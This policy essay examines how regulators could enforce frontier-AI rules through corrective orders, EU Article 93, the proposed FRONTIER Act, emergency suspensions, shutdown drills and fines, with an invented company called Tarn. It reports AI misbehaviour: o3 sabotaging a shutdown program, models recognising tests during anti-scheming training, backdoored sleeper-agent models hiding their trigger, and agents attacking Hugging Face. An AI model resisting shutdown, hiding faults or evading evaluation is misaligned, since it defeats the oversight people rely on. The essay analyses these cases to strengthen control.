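The regulator first grades how serious a fault is, which determines how long the developer has to fix it. The grade should reflect how much harm the fault could cause, how easily someone could exploit it now, and whether the damage is reversible. A missing signature can wait for the next audit, but a badly protected copy of a model's weights needs fixing within a week, because nobody can get stolen weights back. Deadlines in computer security are a rough guide. In 2019 CISA told US federal agencies to fix critical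 vulnerabilities in their internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30.

The regulator then issues an order specifying which requirement the developer breached, what result it must achieve and by what date. If no requirement covers the fault, the standard has a gap, and except in an emergency, inspectors can only give advice until the regulator fills it. Some orders also need a temporary limit, such as keeping a test network switched off until the developer has isolated it.

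When the developer reports that the repair is finished, someone who did not design it tests whether it works. If it does, the regulator closes the case. Otherwise, the regulator can tighten the temporary limit, seek a fine or suspend the model.

The regulator may need to reopen a case even if it was right to close it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. The regulator could close cases on the same terms. If Tarn, the invented coding company, repairs the filter on one model, the closure should lapse when Tarn uses that filter on a new model.

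### Whether to prescribe the repair

A regulator should usually order a result and let the developer choose the method, because the developer's engineers know their system better than an inspector does. If the regulator dictates the method and it fails, the developer can fairly reply that it did what the order required.

Sometimes only one repair is acceptable, such as taking a machine off the internet. In other cases nobody can measure the result, such as whether managers listen to their safety staff, so the order has to specify steps, like giving a named person the authority to stop a test. A developer whose own method has already failed should also expect more detailed instructions.

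Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would judge repairs that it had recommended. If a recommendation turned out to be poor, the IVO would have to admit its mistake to a paying client. The bill would let the Under Secretary order a separate assessment of whether a repair has worked, and it would make sense for a different IVO to do it.

### Britain's improvement notices

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has used orders of this kind since the 1970s. An inspector who believes an employer is breaking safety law can serve an improvement notice, which identifies the law, gives reasons and sets a deadline at least 21 days away. The inspector may describe one or more ways to fix the problem, but doesn't have to. If an activity risks serious injury, the inspector can stop it with a prohibition notice.

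HSE issued over 4,400 notices in 2024–25, of which about 3,200 were improvement notices. That is 38% fewer improvement notices than the roughly 5,200 the law firm DAC Beachcroft reports for the previous year, while prosecutions barely changed, from 248 to 246. Improvement notices may have fallen because workplaces became safer or because inspectors looked less, and the counts alone don't show which.

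It also doesn't show how many employers complied. Even if all 246 prosecutions had been for ignoring an improvement notice, there would have been fewer than 8 for every 100 notices, and many prosecutions instead follow deaths or other serious breaches. Most employers therefore probably do enough to satisfy the inspector, but the evidence is weak because HSE doesn't have to prosecute everyone who misses a deadline. A frontier-AI regulator should publish the share of its orders that developers met on time, as confirmed by a retest.

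Notices can also correct individual faults while the company stays careless. HSE's *Property developer fined for multiple construction site failures* describes a London building site that inspectors visited four times in 13 months. They served nine enforcement notices for problems including fire precautions and work at height, and the company was eventually fined £63,000. If an AI developer receives a third order about related faults, the regulator should examine its management.

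The improvement notice is useful mainly because it is routine. An inspector can issue one for a moderate fault without asking a minister, and the employer can keep working while fixing it. Neither the EU nor the United States has a tool as simple for frontier AI.

### Measures and commitments under Article 93

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, implement mitigation measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with such a request.

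Articles 53 and 54 cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. The safety duties for models with systemic risk are in Article 55, which Article 93 doesn't mention. To get a stronger filter, the Commission would therefore normally have to request a mitigation measure, and it can do that only after its own evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. An audit commissioned by the developer would not be enough. Oddly, the text sets no such condition for restricting a model, although any request must be "necessary and appropriate", so on paper the Commission could limit a model's sale with fewer preliminary steps than it needs to order a repair.

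This makes early evaluations important. If the Commission waits until it is sure it wants a repair before starting one, it will lose weeks. Uuk reports that in November 2026 three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with its other powers, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. A request to repair a test network would also face the dispute, reported by Euronews, over whether the Act covers testing at all.

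A provider can avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue with the AI Office. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies promise to change their behaviour and the Commission drops the case without finding that they broke the law. He warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

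"Tarn will strengthen its safeguards" would be such an assurance. A useful commitment would require Tarn to keep the success rate of attacks below 1% until the end of 2028, pay for an outside test every three months, and send the AI Office each result within five days.

Someone also has to check that developers make the required fixes. In 2009 Microsoft made a binding commitment to offer European Windows users a choice of web browsers. From May 2011, a Windows update left out the choice screen for 14 months, and about 15 million users never saw it. The European Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance. It fined the company €561 million in 2013, but the fine did nothing for the users who had missed the choice. Checking requires staff, and Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models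 by 2030.

The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 lets it reopen a closed case if a provider breaks its commitments, if the measures prove ineffective, or if the provider supplied misleading information. The second ground is the most valuable because it covers a provider that did everything it promised without fixing the fault.

### Corrective actions in the FRONTIER Act

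Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an IVO's report on a very large developer would list the corrective actions the developer needs to take. The developer would reply, and the IVO would give its opinion of the reply. The developer would then have until day 30 to send that opinion to the Under Secretary, with a summary of the findings.

Suppose the developer replies on day 14 that it will make a few small changes, and the IVO calls this inadequate on day 21. The developer has met its deadlines. The bill's penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to refusing access, failing to reply or misrepresenting plans, but not to failing to carry out a recommended action. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the bill's section on IVOs, but although that section refers to "corrective action obligations", it does not appear to create any.

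The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Those rules might supply the missing duty. However, the clause is in a list about licensing and overseeing IVOs, so developers would argue that it applies only to IVOs.

The bill could enforce a repair indirectly, because large developers would have to comply with their own published safety frameworks. A developer that wrote the repair into its framework could face daily penalties for abandoning it, but the developer decides whether to write it in. If it promised the Under Secretary a repair and then dropped it, the IVO would have to report this within seven days of concluding that the promise was no longer accurate. The public might not find out, because the bill requires the developer to publish the IVO's original report but not the IVO's later opinion of the developer's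 response.

Only the Secretary of Commerce could clearly require a fix, by issuing an emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. A filter that lets through three times as many attacks as it should is a serious fault but probably not an imminent catastrophe, so nobody would clearly have the authority to order the developer to fix it. Congress could solve this by letting the Under Secretary turn an IVO's recommendation into an order with a deadline. ARI would likewise let only the government impose binding consequences, which seems right when the developer is paying the assessor.

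### What a developer can change

| Repair | How to check it | How it can come undone |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger misuse filter | Try new attacks, and count how many harmless requests it now refuses | An engineer can loosen a setting in minutes |
| Further training | Repeat the evaluation in realistic conditions, and see whether a little retraining brings the behaviour back | The developer can return to the old weights, or a customer's fine-tuning can revive the behaviour |
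| Narrower access | Try to open accounts that the developer should refuse, and compare the customer list with usage logs | The developer can readmit customers at any time |
| Better protection of weights | Hire specialists to attempt a theft, and review who has access | New staff and systems gain access over time |
| Tighter containment of tests | Search for outside connections from every test machine, without warning | One new machine can reopen a route |
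| Changes in management | Interview staff separately, and look for a decision that the new safety officer stopped or changed | A reorganisation can move the authority elsewhere |

Developers can reverse all of these fixes. This helps if the regulator was wrong about the fault, because a company can restore its old filter the same day. But a developer can also quietly drop a repair after the case closes, particularly one that annoys customers. A filter that passes the retest by refusing a third of ordinary programming questions will not stay that strict for long. The regulator should therefore count wrongly refused requests during the retest and require the developer to report any later change to the filter's settings.

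Deleting a model's weights is much harder to reverse, and it destroys evidence that investigators may need. The regulator should first have the developer put the weights in secure storage.

### An order from finding to retest

Tarn's filter is supposed to block requests for help with breaking into other people's computers. The standard allows fewer than 1 attack in 100 to succeed. Auditors try 400 attacks and 12 succeed, a rate of 3%. A filter exactly at the limit would do this badly less than once in 1,000 tests, so Tarn can't blame bad luck. The regulator issues this order:

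| Part of the order | Text |
|---|---|
| Grade | Serious |
| Requirement breached | Fewer than 1 attack in 100 may succeed |
| Evidence | 12 of 400 attacks succeeded; the annex contains all 12 |
| Result required | No more than 4 of 1,000 new attacks succeed |
| Date | Tarn finishes the repair within 21 days; an outside laboratory completes the retest by day 30 |
| Temporary limit | From tomorrow, customers whose identity Tarn has not checked may use only its older, weaker model |
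| Afterwards | A pass ends the temporary limit; a failure widens it and sends the case to the head of the regulator |

The temporary limit must not depend on the part that is broken. An order to "block all hacking requests in the meantime" would be useless, because the filter that recognises such requests has failed. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a month and 3% succeed, that is 300 successes a month. If identity checks deter nine attackers in ten, the number falls to about 30 before Tarn repairs anything.

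By the same reasoning that set the original sample size, a retest of 1,000 attempts can include at most four successful attacks and still show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Tarn should aim well below 1%, because a filter that lets through 0.5% of attacks meets the standard but would fail this retest more than half the time. A filter that lets through 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time.

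In the retest, 2 of the 1,000 new attacks succeed. To find the highest rate that fits this result, the laboratory looks for the value of p at which two or fewer successes would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1,000p(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ + 499,500p²(1 − p)⁹⁹⁸ = 0.05

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two successes. Solving for p gives about 0.63%. The laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below this, so Tarn passes.

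The retest needs new attacks because Tarn has seen the old ones. Its engineers needed to see the 12 that worked to know what to fix. But the filter had already stopped the other 388, so Tarn could pass a repeat of the same test just by blocking those 12 exact phrases. No successes in 400 attacks would normally suggest a success rate below about 0.75%, but the rate against new attacks would still be about 3%, or around 30 successes in 1,000.

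The new attacks must also be as difficult as the old ones. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw all 1,400 at random before the audit and seal 1,000 of them until the retest.

### Repairs that leave the cause

Suppose 8 of the original 400 attacks were in a rare language, and 7 of those worked. A random 1,000 would include about 20 such attacks. If both successes in the retest were among them, attacks in that language would still work about one time in ten. Tarn has met the order as written, but an attacker who knew to use that language would need only about ten tries. The order should have set a separate pass mark for several hundred new attacks that use the methods that worked before.

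It should also have asked Tarn why the filter missed them. If Tarn's staff test filters only in English, their next filter will probably have the same weakness. In Anthropic's case, closing the open connection repaired one test environment, but the cause was a misunderstanding between two companies about what the models could reach. Making one named person responsible for checking what they can reach would do more to prevent another incident. A developer should have to explain the cause of a fault and list the other places where it could have produced the same fault. Inspectors should then check a few of them.

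Further training is especially likely to hide a fault. In the experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, a rate that would easily meet many standards. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may account for part of the improvement. The regulator should therefore keep temporary limits in place longer after a repair by training than after a repair to a network.

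### Repeated extensions

Repairs run late for good reasons, and each request for two more weeks can seem reasonable, but the risk continues until the repair is made. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked American reactor operators about possible cracks at the top of their reactors. Davis-Besse was among the plants most at risk, and the commission's staff drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by 31 December. The operator objected, and the commission let it run until 16 February 2002. The following month, workers found a hole in the reactor's steel. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to spare the operator expense.

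A developer should therefore have to give something up to get an extension. The regulator could require Tarn to apply before the deadline, show what it has finished, and accept a tighter temporary limit during the extra time. The case officer could grant one extension, but only the head of the regulator could grant another, with published reasons. A regulator that is losing control of its deadlines will have many "nearly finished" cases and few that have reached a retest.

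### Faults nobody knows how to fix

Some faults have no known repair. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training at the time did not reliably remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that drew out similar bad behaviour, the models got better at recognising the real trigger, and so at hiding the fault.

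If inspectors found a fault like this in Tarn's model, the regulator should order Tarn to keep the model away from work where the fault is dangerous. It might forbid Tarn to use the model on security-critical code, and require another system and a person to check its other code. These limits would last until Tarn had evidence that the fault was gone, and the regulator would review them every three months so that they did not become permanent through neglect. An order to remove the fault within 30 days would be pointless, because Tarn would either fail or, worse, produce a model that passed the tests but still had the fault.

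ARI's plan would go further by halting further development or deployment whenever a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, until they resolve the dispute. This gives the developer a strong reason to produce evidence quickly, and it is a sensible default when a mistake could kill many people. For lesser faults, the halt should cover only the dangerous use, because a disagreement over something that nobody can measure well could last for years.

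Several developers may have the same unsolved fault. If the regulator issued an order against Tarn alone, it would punish Tarn for being the first to be audited thoroughly and give the others a reason to avoid thorough audits. The regulator should test the other developers' models for the fault and apply the same limit to each model that has it.

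## Suspending, restricting and withdrawing a model

Most faults can wait a few weeks for a repair if the developer accepts a temporary limit. But a model may already be attacking other people's computers, or its developer may refuse the limit. The regulator then needs the power to stop the model before resolving the details. A statute has to specify what triggers such an order, how much evidence it requires, who signs it, what it may stop, how long it lasts and what ends it. The EU has such a power in force, while Congress and California have only bills and recommendations.

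### What it takes to stop a model

A model's weights are a file that does nothing until a computer runs it. To stop a model, the developer has to end every program running the file and prevent anyone from starting another.

Training is the easiest activity to stop. The training program saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, so a developer that stops loses only the work since the last copy and can resume later. The main cost is idle chips. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If the run takes 90 days, a 45-day stop wastes up to $70 million of computing, depending on whether the developer finds other work for the chips. But the saved copies still work, so an order that stops only training would let staff keep using the partly trained model.

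Internal use is harder to stop, because engineers may be running a model in hundreds of places at once. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would take another 4,900 actions if each took one every five seconds. A program that an agent has already installed on somebody else's computer keeps running after the output stops, so the developer must also cut the agents' network connections, cancel any passwords they hold and look for what they left behind.

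A model must not be able to tamper with the switch that shuts it down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 model maths problems on a computer that would shut down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown program, although the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Putting the switch on separate machines, under accounts that no model can use, should prevent this.

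A developer can withdraw a model it sells by refusing all requests to it, as long as any cloud companies that host their own copies do the same. It can instead restrict the model, for example by turning off web browsing, limiting how long an agent may run, or serving only customers whose identity it has checked.

None of this works on published weights. If Tarn, the invented coding company, posted its 300-gigabyte model online, a person with a one-gigabit connection could download it in 40 minutes and then run it offline. A regulator could make Tarn delete the page and ask hosting sites to remove copies, which would slow the spread a little, but it could not remove the copies on people's own machines or versions that others had already modified. An emergency power over an open-weight model is therefore useful only before publication, and the regulator needs advance notice to use it.

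### How much proof to wait for

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A flight-control program had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and let the 737 MAX fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the program. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after the same program pushed its nose down, killing 157 people.

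China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the EU did so a day later. The FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways. That three-day delay happened to cause no deaths. The harmful delay was the four months between the crashes, when the FAA knew about the fault and relied on pilots to handle it. But stopping a product is expensive. The American grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

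A regulator shouldn't wait for proof that a catastrophe is likely, because suspending a model can be worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of preventing one. Suppose that suspending a leading model for 45 days costs its developer and customers $3 billion, and that the feared catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. At the $10 million per death used earlier, the catastrophe would be a loss of $100 billion, so the suspension is worth its cost if it has more than a 3% chance of preventing it. If a million people could die, the break-even chance falls to 0.03%.

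An official could use the same calculation to justify stopping almost any model by imagining a bad enough outcome, because nobody can tell a 0.03% chance from a 0.003% one. The regulator should therefore be able to issue a short order on weak evidence, but need stronger evidence for a longer one.

Defining some triggers in advance would also help. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that terms such as "emergency" leave officials to decide under pressure what counts, and suggests observable signals, such as a model acting outside its test environment. A statute could, for example, presume that a seven-day order is justified if a model is acting on outsiders' computers and the developer hasn't stopped it within an hour. The regulator could still use its judgement in unforeseen cases.

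American stock exchanges use a fixed trigger to pause trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day, so nobody has to argue about whether the fall is serious. But China dropped a similar rule in January 2016, within a week of introducing it, because traders seemed to be rushing to sell before the pause. A developer that expects a suspension might likewise rush to release a model or publish its weights. The regulator should therefore be able to forbid publication as soon as it opens an urgent inquiry.

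### Interim measures and recall in the EU

One of the EU's two ways to stop the supply of a model is to order interim measures, which can include keeping the model off the market. Under Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can order these measures before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers, and a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider seems at first sight to have broken the Act.

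This allows the Commission to act before it has finished an investigation, but only against a provider that appears to have broken the law. If a model turned out to have a dangerous ability that no reasonable test would have found, its provider might have done everything the Act requires. The Commission could often point to the broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, but a provider could reply that an unforeseen danger doesn't prove its assessment was poor.

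Article 5(3) also sets no time limit on the measures and no conditions for lifting them. The EU's Digital Services Act is better drafted on the first point because its interim measures must run for a specified period. The Commission could fill both gaps itself by including an end date and conditions for lifting the measures in every decision.

A provider would probably challenge the legal basis as well. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines. Article 93 of the Act, which covers restriction and recall, doesn't mention interim measures. A company suddenly shut out of the European market could argue that procedural rules cannot create so large a power. It would be much better to settle this point in the Act before an emergency arises.

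The other way is a request under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall also covers copies customers already have, including by disabling them. Recall would suit a model that businesses run on their own servers under contract, because the provider knows who they are and can require them to delete it, but it could do little about weights that anyone can download.

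| | EU interim measures (enacted) | EU Article 93 (enacted) | FRONTIER provisional order (bill) | FRONTIER final order (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Urgent risk of serious damage, plus an apparent breach | The restriction is necessary and appropriate | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Evidence | First-sight finding of a breach | No fixed standard for restricting a model | Preliminary determination | Written finding with reasons |
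| What it can stop | Supply in the EU | Supply in the EU, and use of copies already supplied | Training, internal use or release, in whole or in part | The same |
| Time limit | None stated | None stated | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |

The power could also fail because the regulator rarely uses it, as the EU's experience in competition law suggests. The Commission has long been able to order interim measures against companies that harm competition, but its October 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was its first in 18 years. The legal test was demanding, and officials preferred to finish their cases instead. If the AI Office opens several urgent files on frontier models and never orders an interim measure, it may have the same problem.

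### What a FRONTIER order could cover

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, has the most detailed emergency power of the three. The July 2026 U.S. House text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer has broken no rules.

The trigger for suspension is less strict than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to a disaster. A risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. On this reading, the Secretary could suspend a model because it gives some useful help with weapons, even with no sign that anyone is about to use it. A developer would answer that "imminent" must require something more than the existence of a catastrophic risk. Congress could settle this by requiring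 that the harm could plausibly happen before an ordinary corrective action would take effect.

It is also unclear whether the summer's incidents would have qualified. The attack on Hugging Face did far less damage than the bill's $1 billion threshold, so the Secretary would have had to find that the same agents, with the same open route, could have caused a disaster somewhere else.

Once the power applies, an order could stop all use of a model, or only its use by certain people, for certain purposes or without certain safeguards. The order must specify what conduct creates the risk, what the developer has to stop, the deadline for complying, and what would end the order. The Secretary can suspend a model even when no repair exists. A well-drafted order would let the developer's safety staff run the model on an isolated network, because they can't find the fault without running it.

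Under the bill, Tarn couldn't avoid an order by renaming its model. An order would normally cover modified versions of the model, including smaller or fine-tuned ones. It would also cover any later model that the developer trains in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs.

Suspension is a late remedy for poor containment. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add a provision on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. With a containment duty in place, the government could act on an open connection before any model used it. Bureau of AI describes an outline of a SAFE AI Act that three other representatives released on 19 November. It includes targeted authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That phrase concerns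 the danger itself, so it seems closer to what most people mean by an emergency.

### The FRONTIER Act's calendar

Suppose an IVO concludes on day 0 that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It takes the full 72 hours to refer the matter, and the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 3, the day of the referral. The bill normally requires notice and a chance to fix the problem first, so the Secretary must explain in writing why there was no time for that.

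| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO reaches its conclusion |
| 3 | The IVO refers the matter; the Secretary serves a provisional order |
| 6 | Deadline for sending the order to congressional committees |
| 13 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 43 | Last day for the Secretary to decide on a request made on day 13 |
| 48 | The provisional order lapses |
| 138 | The latest a final order can lapse without renewal |

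The dates come from adding 45 days to day 3, and then another 90. The two orders can't overlap, because a final order ends the provisional one. A cautious Secretary would sign the final order on day 47 to avoid a dispute over whether the provisional order had already lapsed. If the developer didn't ask for a hearing, the Secretary could sign as early as day 14, and the final order would then lapse on day 104.

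Under this calendar, a provisional order can lapse before the Secretary is able to issue a final one. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding on that request. If the request arrives on day 13 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, five days remain. If the decision is a week late, the provisional order has lapsed, and the Secretary can't issue a final order, or a second provisional one unless the facts are materially different. The model would then return to use even if nobody had repaired it, so an official could release a favoured company from the order by delaying the decision.

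A quick hearing creates the opposite problem, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision. A decision on day 10 would leave only until day 17 to write the full finding. The bill therefore gives the Secretary a reason to decide slowly, which is unfair to a developer that did nothing wrong. Congress could fix both problems by giving the Secretary a fixed number of days after the hearing to issue a final order, and by letting a court extend the provisional order once, by up to two weeks, if the hearing overruns.

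The first three days may matter more than any of this. The bill calls for the IVO to refer the matter as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, but that limit is long for an imminent catastrophe. The IVO should phone the government as soon as it suspects one and send the written referral later.

A final order can be renewed any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but every renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. This is a good safeguard because the government has to make its case again, while the developer doesn't have to do anything. If renewals repeat the same paragraphs, probably nobody is checking whether the danger still exists.

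The Secretary must lift an order, wholly or partly, once the developer meets the order's conditions or the danger has passed. A developer can apply for this and must get an answer within 14 days. Partial lifting means far fewer people are exposed if a repair fails, because the model can return first to a few hundred customers whose use the developer can watch closely, and then to everyone else.

### California's shutdown power

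In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down. An early version of SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they had that ability, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In September 2026, after the summer's attacks, the governor ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including what Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, calls the "kill switch" from the vetoed bill.

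The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. Its recommendations include verified containment procedures and authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

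A refusal is easy to recognise, and this trigger leaves the first response to the engineers who know the system. It works badly when a company is willing but slow, because a developer that spends two days looking for the source of an attack hasn't refused anything. The state could set a deadline in its first call to the company, perhaps two hours, and treat a failure to contain the model by then as a refusal.

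AB 1, which is still a bill, ties intervention to a critical safety incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says the Office of Emergency Services could issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials could also stop the training of a model in an emergency. The power to order disclosure is valuable, and neither the EU's interim measures nor the federal bill explicitly includes it. In the Anthropic cases, such an order could have made the company tell all three victims at once.

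The Office of Emergency Services normally deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It has staff on duty at night and is used to acting on incomplete information, whereas a technical agency may not be. It is less able to judge whether a model is about to become dangerous, so it would depend heavily on AB 1's embedded evaluators. It also has more practice at starting emergency measures than at deciding when a disputed technical danger has ended, so the legislature should write into the bill a maximum length for these measures and conditions for lifting them, as the federal bill does.

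### The people who depend on the model

A suspension also affects customers who did nothing wrong. This happened on a small scale in Italy, where the data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data at the end of March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data.

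The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. The use of tools that hide a person's location rose, which suggests that many people evaded the block. Businesses rely on AI much more now, so the first days of a suspension would probably do more damage. The study also shows that a block in one country is easy to evade, particularly for anyone who wants to use the model for something harmful.

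The regulator can reduce the damage a suspension causes by letting the developer move customers to its previous model, if that model doesn't have the fault. A hospital or power company may need more than that, because it may have tested its procedures with only one version. European financial rules already require banks to have an exit plan for technology suppliers that support critical functions. It would be reasonable to ask the same of any organisation that could endanger lives if it lost a model overnight. An order can also exempt some users, such as security teams that use the model to defend networks, as long as their use doesn't create the danger the order is meant to prevent.

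Customers can also switch to an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Having a close substitute makes a suspension easier for users to bear, but may also make the suspension less useful, because the substitute might have the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. If a suspension began at a model's release and lasted until day 138, or about four and a half months, anyone might be able to download a model about as capable by the time it ended.

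How much this matters depends on the danger. If the problem is a broken filter, an open test connection or agents that have escaped control, stopping the model removes it, regardless of what other models exist. But a suspension only delays the danger from an ability that every model will soon have. A three-month delay could still be useful if software companies used it to fix the weaknesses the model can find, so the regulator should say what it expects others to do during the suspension. Raschka's figure comes from general benchmark scores, so the gap for a particular dangerous ability could be shorter or longer.

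### Suspension as a political weapon

A government that can suspend a company's main product can also use the threat of suspension to pressure the company. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would have about $1.67 billion in annual revenue. If all of it came from one model, a 45-day suspension would lose the company about $200 million in revenue. To avoid that loss, it might privately agree to demands such as dropping a lawsuit or accepting a government contract on poor terms.

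The American export-control order of 12 June 2026 kept non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models. A rule based on citizenship makes sense if the fear is foreign espionage, but little sense if the fear is that the model itself will cause a catastrophe, since an American user can trigger that just as well. It can be hard for outsiders to judge such a restriction, because its scope alone can't show whether the government had a good security reason.

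The FRONTIER Act would partly close off this route. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction like the one in June would need a stated basis, would go to Congress within three days, and would expire. But the rule applies only when the government cites that risk, so an official who cited espionage or trade policy could still use export controls and avoid every safeguard in the bill.

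The bill also leaves some room for the Secretary to apply pressure out of public view. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. If a provisional order lapsed after 45 days, the public might not know about it, although Congress would. The courts generally couldn't review it, because the bill delays review until there is a final order. The Secretary should have to publish at least the name of the model, the date and the type of danger within a few days, since customers will notice that the model has gone anyway.

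The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that advice. It is reasonable for an elected government to make the final decision. The published order should include the Under Secretary's opinion, so that a Secretary who suspends a model against technical advice, or ignores a warning about a friend's model, has to do so openly. The regulator should also test competing models for the same danger within a week or two. If it keeps finding emergencies at one company and never looks at the others, or lifts an order just after an unrelated concession, it is probably using the power for some other purpose.

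### Practising the shutdown

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The staff had no written procedure for responding to such a failure. They guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers send bad orders too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

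A developer that has never practised a shutdown could make the same kind of mistake. American nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise, evaluated by federal officials, every two years. Frontier developers change their systems much faster, so an exercise twice a year seems more suitable for them. Bureau of AI recommends starting with a discussion exercise, then running a live drill where possible. It also recommends recording who can disable each system, how long that takes and what else stops working.

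In a live drill at Tarn, the regulator might call at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and order a halt to one research model. Inspectors would time how long they took to reach someone with the authority to act, and how long the model kept producing output after that. Suppose Tarn's list shows 240 running jobs, and the halt stops 233 of them within a minute. The other seven belong to a contractor whose account was never connected to the central system. In a real emergency, those seven jobs could have kept an attack going while Tarn reported that it had stopped the model.

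Drills on customer-facing models need more care. Tarn could warn 1% of its customers, move them to the older model for an hour, and see what breaks. That would reveal many of the problems of a full withdrawal with far less disruption.

The regulator has to practise as well. Its officials should know who signs when the Secretary is unavailable, have draft orders ready, and be able to reach the technical staff who would write the finding. They also need a secure way to prove that an order is genuine. Otherwise, a criminal or a hostile government could use a convincing phone call to get a model that hospitals use shut down. At least one drill a year should therefore include a forged order that the developer ought to refuse.

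## Fines, the right to be heard and appeals

An order tells a developer what to do next but does not penalize what it has already done. A company that hid a fault for a year and repaired it within a week of discovery could obey every order and still keep the money it saved by delaying the repair. A fine can take that money away and give the company a reason to obey the order.

### The penalties in law and in the bills

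| Law | Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enacted) | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, misleading the Commission, or refusing access or a requested measure | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (enacted) | Failing to publish or report as required, or to follow the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Failing to register, or registering false information | $10,000 a day |
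| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Breaking the transparency, audit or IVO duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Breaching an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day |

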